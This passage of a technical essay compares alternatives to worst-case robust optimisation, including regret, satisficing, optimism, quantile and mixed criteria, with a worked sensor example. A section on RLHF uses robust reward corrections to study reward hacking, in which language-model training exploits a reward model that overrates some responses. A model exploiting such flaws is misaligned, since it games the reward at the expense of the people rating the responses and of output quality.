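In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage objected to the rule of minimising the greatest loss. He thought it far too pessimistic, and pointed out that in some problems it tells people to act as if they knew nothing, however much evidence they have. The game in which an adversary may attach any label to any input is a case of this, since the best prediction there is uniform whatever the training data. The alternative associated with Savage is to minimise the greatest regret:

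$$\min_\theta \max_{Q\in\mathcal U}\Big[R_Q(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} R_Q(\theta')\Big].$$

The second term is the lowest risk that any allowed model could reach on $Q$. Subtracting it removes the loss that no model could avoid, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing a distribution that is equally hard for every model.

The drifting sensor shows the difference. Write $s = 1.25 + d^2$. If the designer knew the drift $d$, the best weight on the reading would be $1/s$, and the regret of any other weight $a$ is

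$$s\,(a - 1/s)^2 .$$

For drifts up to 3, this is always greatest at one end of the range, either $d=0$ or $d=3$. Making the two ends equal gives

$$a = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1.25 \times 10.25}} = 0.28,$$

which is the geometric mean of the best weights for the two ends, 0.80 and 0.10.

| Criterion | $a$ | Risk at $d=0$ | Risk at $d=1$ | Risk at $d=3$ | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 5.96 | 5.06 |
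| Least greatest risk | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Least greatest regret | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 1.24 | 0.34 |

The regret criterion gives a lower risk than the strict worst case for any drift below about 2, and a higher risk above that. At a drift of 3, it does worse than ignoring the sensor, which has a risk of 1.00. If the sensor drifts by 3 only 5% of the time, the regret criterion has an average risk of 0.57, compared with 0.82 for the strict worst case and 0.49 for ordinary training. In this example, regret therefore removes much, but not all, of the risk added by excessive caution.

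Regret also depends on which models the designer allows, including those that aren't chosen. Suppose the predictor may add a constant. Someone who knew the drift could then subtract it, so the lowest possible risk would be 0.20 at every drift. Regret becomes the risk minus 0.20, and both criteria choose $a = 0.10$ with a constant of zero. Allowing the constant therefore moves the answer from 0.28 to 0.10, even though the chosen predictor doesn't use it. For the same reason, regret doesn't help in the game with free labels. For each labelling, some unrestricted model fits perfectly, so regret equals loss and the uniform prediction is again the best choice.

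Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, applied the criterion to the usual DRO setting, where the test distribution is some reweighting of the training data. They show that DRO does not guarantee small regret on every distribution in the set, while minimising the largest regret does so under suitable conditions. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) cites an earlier use of the idea in machine learning, a 2007 minimax-regret classifier for uncertain class frequencies. The calibrated version of group DRO and the excess loss in DoReMi, which stop hard groups from taking all the weight, also use this kind of comparison.

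A drawback is that the learner must estimate the best reachable risk for each distribution as well as the model's own, which is hard for distributions far from the training data. At a chi-square distance of $\delta$, reweighting $n$ examples gives roughly the precision of $n/(1+\delta)$ unweighted ones. If a group grows from 1% of the data to all of it, 1,000 examples give the precision of about 10. Agarwal and Zhang also give a version with stronger guarantees for cases where some test distributions resemble the training data more than others.

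### Extrapolating from differences between groups

David Krueger and colleagues proposed risk extrapolation in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020). One form of it is harsher than group DRO. As *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) sets it out, the adversary chooses group weights that sum to 1 but may be negative, down to a limit $\lambda_{\min}$:

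$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\sum_e\lambda_e=1,\;\lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}}\; \sum_e \lambda_e R_e(\theta).$$

A negative weight on one group extrapolates the trend between groups beyond the range seen in training. In the coloured-digit task, predicting from colour gives training error rates of 10% and 20% in the two groups, and predicting from shape gives 25% in both, so group DRO selects colour. With $\lambda_{\min} = -1$, the adversary puts a weight of 2 on the group with the higher error and $-1$ on the other. The weighted error is then $2\times 0.20 - 0.10 = 0.30$ for colour and still 0.25 for shape, so the criterion selects shape. The test group, where colour is wrong 90% of the time, corresponds to weights of 8 and $-7$.

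In practice, Krueger and colleagues found it smoother to add a penalty on the variance of the risks:

$$\min_\theta\; \sum_e R_e(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\big).$$

The variance penalty replaces the hard maximum with a trade-off, but it can favour a model with higher risk in every group. In the earlier example of two groups with means 0 and 2 and variances 1 and 9, group DRO predicts 2, with risks of 5 and 9. With $\lambda = 1$, the variance penalty moves the prediction to 2.33, which raises both risks. As $\lambda$ grows, the prediction approaches 3, where both risks are 10.

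Extrapolation also assumes that the trend between training groups will continue, and that assumption failed for the most distant states in Qiao and Peng's north-to-south temperature test.

### A target instead of a radius

A designer who cannot say how far conditions will shift may still know what loss is acceptable. Robust satisficing, due to Long, Sim and Zhou, starts from a target $\tau$ and looks for the model whose loss rises above it most slowly as conditions move away from the training data:

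$$\min_{\theta,\,k\ge 0}\; k \quad\text{subject to}\quad R_Q(\theta) \le \tau + k\,W(Q,\hat P)\;\;\text{for every } Q.$$

The constraint applies to every distribution $Q$, so there is no uncertainty set to choose, but it allows a higher loss on distributions further from the observed data $\hat P$. The target must be at least the ordinary model's loss on $\hat P$, since otherwise no model satisfies the constraint at $Q = \hat P$.

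If we measure the sensor's shift by $d^2$, then $k = a^2$, because the risk is its value without drift plus $a^2d^2$. Satisficing therefore chooses the smallest weight that meets the target when the sensor does not drift. A target of 0.30, which is 1.5 times the ordinary model's risk, gives $a = 0.52$ and guarantees a risk of at most $0.30 + 0.27d^2$. Worst-case training for drifts up to 0.83 would have given the same predictor. In this example, satisficing only gives another way of choosing among the models that worst-case training can produce. It is easier to use for someone who can say how much accuracy they would give up but not how much drift to expect.

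*Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) reports that satisficing solutions dominated those of robust optimisation in Long and colleagues' numerical studies. It also cites work in which satisficing generally did better on well-known supervised-learning datasets. Because that work used cross-validation to set both the target and the radius, its results are weak evidence about large shifts.

The theory is also limited. According to *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026), the first statistical guarantees for satisficing date only from 2024, and their error term grows in proportion to the Wasserstein distance between training and test data. Raising $\tau$ loosens that bound without guaranteeing any gain in robustness. In the sensor example, a higher target does improve robustness, lowering $k$ from 0.64 to 0.27, but the general bound does not capture this gain.

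### Optimism

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021), in *A Data-Driven Approach to Beating SAA Out-of-Sample*, turned the adversary into an ally. In terms of losses, their optimistic problem is

$$\min_\theta\,\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta)] + \tfrac1\kappa D_f(Q\,\|\,\hat P)\Big\},$$

where a larger $\kappa$ lets the helper reweight the data further in the model's favour. The pessimistic version maximises over $Q$ and subtracts the penalty.

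This analysis concerns sampling error. A small amount of pessimism or optimism barely changes the expected loss of the decision that unlimited data would give, because that decision is already optimal and the loss is flat around it. But it can change how much the decision varies from one sample to another, and that effect is proportional to the amount. So if a little pessimism makes the average result worse, a little optimism makes it better, except in the special case where the effect is exactly zero.

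The example is a shop that buys items at 9 and sells them at 10. Demand is usually a little above 250, but one time in ten it falls below 250, by 60 on average. Over 5,000 simulated datasets of 30 observations each, ordinary optimisation earned 189 on average. No pessimistic setting earned more than this, while the best optimistic setting earned 193.

The gain comes with a loss of robustness. For small reweightings of the data, the expected reward falls at a rate proportional to its variance. Gotoh and colleagues prove that a slightly optimistic decision has a higher variance than the ordinary one, and a slightly pessimistic decision has a lower one. In the shop, the extra 2% of profit came with a large increase in variance. The gain from the best setting also shrinks with the square of the sample size, so doubling the data leaves about a quarter of it.

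It is also hard to tell whether to choose optimism or pessimism. When Gotoh and colleagues estimated the best setting by resampling the data, they got its sign right in 88% of trials with 30 observations but only 49% with 15, which is no better than chance. A shop owner who wrongly chose optimism would lose some profit and some robustness.

### Most cases instead of all

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, relaxed adversarial training by asking for robustness to most small changes to an input instead of all of them. If $\Delta$ is a random perturbation, the objective is

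$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\,q_{1-\rho}\big(\ell(\theta;\,x+\Delta,\,y)\big)\Big],$$

where $q_{1-\rho}$ is the loss that a share $1-\rho$ of the perturbations do not exceed. Setting $\rho = 0$ restores the worst case. They report a better balance between average and worst-case performance on three image datasets, and a considerably lower computing cost than adversarial training.

Softening the criterion is harmless if perturbations are random. Suppose a classifier fails on 1% of the small perturbations of some photograph. With $\rho = 0.05$, the objective does not penalise these failures. Camera noise will then cause an error in about one shot in a hundred, but an attacker who can search for the bad perturbations will find one every time.

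Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, applied the same idea to whole domains. They assume that the training and test domains are independent draws from one larger distribution over domains, so the shifts seen in training are a guide to how large future ones will be. The model then minimises a quantile of its risk across domains:

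$$\min_\theta\; \inf\big\{t : \Pr\nolimits_e\big(R_e(\theta)\le t\big)\ge\alpha\big\}.$$

Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), describes $\alpha$ as an interpretable setting for how conservative the model should be. Training minimises the value that the risk on a new domain stays below with probability $\alpha$, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the worst case.

If the sensor's drift follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, then 90% of drifts are smaller than 1.64. For any weight, the risk rises with the size of the drift, so choosing $\alpha = 0.9$ is equivalent to worst-case training with $D = 1.64$, which gives $a = 0.25$. Records of past drift can therefore be used to choose $D$, which the strict method leaves to judgement.

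However, a quantile does not depend on the values beyond it. The sensor in the earlier example works 95% of the time and otherwise drifts by 3. At $\alpha = 0.95$ the drift does not affect the criterion, which gives the ordinary predictor, whose risk is 5.96 when the sensor drifts. At any higher $\alpha$ the criterion gives the full worst-case predictor, with a weight of 0.10, and no value of $\alpha$ gives a predictor between these two.

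A high quantile also takes many domains to estimate. For a fixed model and $m$ independent domains, the probability that the risk on a new domain is no higher than the highest risk among the $m$ is $m/(m+1)$. This probability is 75% with the three training domains of a dataset like PACS, and reaching 95% takes 19 domains. A claim about $\alpha = 0.95$ based on three domains therefore depends on an assumption about the shape of the risk distribution.

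### Mixing the average and the worst case

The most direct compromise is a weighted sum:

$$\min_\theta\;(1-\beta)\,R_{\hat P}(\theta) + \beta\max_{Q\in\mathcal U}R_Q(\theta).$$

Wang, Wang and Honorio (2023), in *Learning Against Distributional Uncertainty*, derive it from Bayesian statistics. A common Bayesian method averages the observed data with a prior guess at the distribution, giving the guess weight $\beta$. Designers seldom have a good guess, so Wang and colleagues use the worst distribution in a ball around the data instead.

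Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, extend the analysis to any uncertainty set. They point out that the weighted sum is a form of DRO with a smaller set, which contains only the mixtures $(1-\beta)\hat P + \beta Q$. They credit Shehadeh and Tucker with trying the compromise in 2022 on disaster relief plans, where it was less cautious than DRO and led to a better response than the ordinary plan.

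Both papers prove that some $\beta$ makes the estimated cost correct on average. Ordinary training tends to underestimate the lowest achievable cost and DRO tends to overestimate it, so a value between the two must be right. This addresses the loose guarantee, but the theorem does not identify the right $\beta$, and Wang and colleagues treat it as a setting to tune.

Their experiments separate pairs of similar handwritten digits, such as 1 and 7, over 100 random splits of the data. The mixed objective did slightly better than pure DRO, and both beat ordinary training. Values of $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.7 gave similar accuracy. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to the flexibility of an extra parameter. The experiments involve no real shift, because the test images came from the same source as the training images.

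Mixing does not fix the third fault, that the worst-case criterion gives no gain over ordinary error. Over a chi-square ball, a classifier with error rate $e$ has a mixed score of $e + \beta\sqrt{\delta e(1-e)}$. This score still rises with $e$, so it ranks classifiers exactly as ordinary error does.

If the designer knows how often the shift occurs, the mixture can give the lowest possible average risk. For the sensor that drifts by 3 in 5% of cases, setting $\beta = 0.05$ gives $a = 0.59$ and an average risk of 0.41, the lowest any weight can achieve.

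### Language models and the rewards people would give

Researchers now test these criteria on training from human feedback. Developers fit a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a response, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. After a while the scores keep rising but the responses get worse, because training favours responses that the reward model overrates. The uncertain distribution here is the distribution of rewards people would actually give.

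Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a range of plausible rewards $r$ for each response, such as the scores of several reward models. An adversary may shift probability towards the low ones but pays $\beta$ for each unit of relative entropy. The resulting reward is

$$\tilde r = -\beta\ln\mathbb E\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

A very large $\beta$ gives the average score, and $\beta$ near zero gives the lowest. If the rewards are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula becomes $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which matches a penalty on disagreement that developers already used. Reversing the signs gives an optimistic version that raises the reward of uncertain responses.

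The variance shortcut can be far too pessimistic. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 1 and two give it $-1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exact formula gives $-0.84$, but the shortcut gives $-2.6$, well below any model's score. Hahami and colleagues illustrate the same problem, though they still recommend the shortcut as a default for small collections of models, where the finer details of the distribution are hard to estimate. Their paper is theoretical and has no training experiments. They also stress that the correction helps only if the measured spread reflects how wrong the reward model may be.

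Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use regret instead. Minimising worst-case regret is usually much harder than minimising worst-case loss, and some classical versions are NP-hard. They found that the problem simplifies if one treats each prompt separately. Let $\hat r_i$ be the predicted reward of response $i$ and $\pi_i$ the probability that the language model gives it, and let the true rewards differ from the predictions by at most $\delta$ in total. The two criteria are then

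$$\text{DRO:}\;\;\max_\pi\Big\{\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i - \delta\max_i\pi_i\Big\},\qquad \text{regret:}\;\;\max_\pi\Big\{\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i - \max_i(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)\Big\}.$$

DRO penalises putting a lot of probability on any one response, good or bad, whereas the regret criterion penalises giving too little probability to a response that scores well and might be the best.

Suppose three responses have predicted rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0, and $\delta = 2$. DRO gives each a probability of one third, so it makes no use of the reward model. The regret criterion gives them probabilities of 53%, 43% and 3%. If the predictions are right, the average reward is 0.60 under DRO and 0.88 under the regret criterion.

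Wang and colleagues prove that the regret solution gets at least as much reward as the DRO solution whenever the reward model ranks the responses correctly, even if its scores are wrong. If the ranking is wrong, the regret solution can get less. For example, if people would really give the third response a reward of 2, which the same $\delta$ allows, the average reward is 1.27 for DRO and 0.95 for regret. Responses that exploit a flaw in the reward model are the ones it ranks too high, so the theorem does not cover the failure that motivates the method.

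A real language model has too many possible responses to list, so the practical algorithm samples a group of responses to each prompt and adds a bonus based on the regret formula to their rewards. The "hard" version gives the bonus to a single response in the group, while the "soft" version spreads it over several. The researchers combined the soft version with a $\delta$ that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point and the reward model becomes more likely to be wrong.

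They tested the method on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and used a second, larger reward model as the judge. The table shows the highest improvement each method reached according to that judge, averaged over five runs. PPO and GRPO are standard training algorithms with no robust correction.

| Method | Peak improvement, judge | Improvement in training reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
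| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 |
| Regret, hard | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Regret, soft with growing $\delta$ | 1.43 | 2.53 |

Strict DRO was so cautious that it did worse than no protection. Changing the criterion to regret recovered most of the loss, but the hard version still did worse than PPO and GRPO. The softened bonus and the growing $\delta$ therefore contributed as much to the final version's lead as regret did.

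The judge is a reward model that matched the training reward model on 86% of comparisons. It never supplied the training signal, but Wang and colleagues used it to set the starting $\delta$ and tune other settings. It is unknown whether the ranking of methods would hold for human raters or for a model hundreds of times larger.

### The case for keeping the strict worst case

People who keep the strict criterion can reply that each softer rule depends on a number nobody can check in advance. The table applies three of these rules to the sensor.

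| Rule | What the designer must supply | $a$ | Risk at $d=0$ | Risk at $d=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | An acceptable risk of 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 2.71 |
| Mixture | A 5% weight on a drift of 3 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 3.37 |
| Quantile | A bell curve for drift, and $\alpha=0.9$ | 0.25 | 0.57 | 1.15 |

All three, like the regret rule, do worse than ignoring the sensor if it drifts by 3. If the readings control a process that fails once the expected squared error exceeds 1, only the strict plan, with its risk of 0.90, is safe. If the 5% was a guess and the true figure is 30%, the mixture's average risk is 1.19 instead of 0.41.

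Validation data offer limited help in choosing between optimism and pessimism. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, treat this choice as a hyperparameter to tune, and find that the best method varies with the task, the performance metric and the validation data. Developers whose validation data contain no examples of the rare shift will tend to choose settings that don't protect against it.

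Rare failures may also do more harm than common ones. With a 5% chance of a drift of 3, the strict plan beats the regret plan on average only if errors during the drift are about 16 times as harmful as errors at other times. That is plausible for a thermometer in a reactor but unlikely for one in an office. A designer who knew both the probability and the harm could minimise the weighted average and would need neither plan. The strict rule is meant for someone who knows neither. Gotoh and colleagues similarly argue that people who judge DRO by whether it beats ordinary optimisation on average overlook its main benefit, which is lower sensitivity to errors in the model.

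The strict rule also depends on a number that can't be verified, because the designer has to choose where the uncertainty set ends. Planning for drifts up to 3 instead of 2 raises the sensor's risk without drift from 0.66 to 0.82. A designer who accepts this increase has judged that drifts between 2 and 3 are likely enough, or harmful enough, to justify it.
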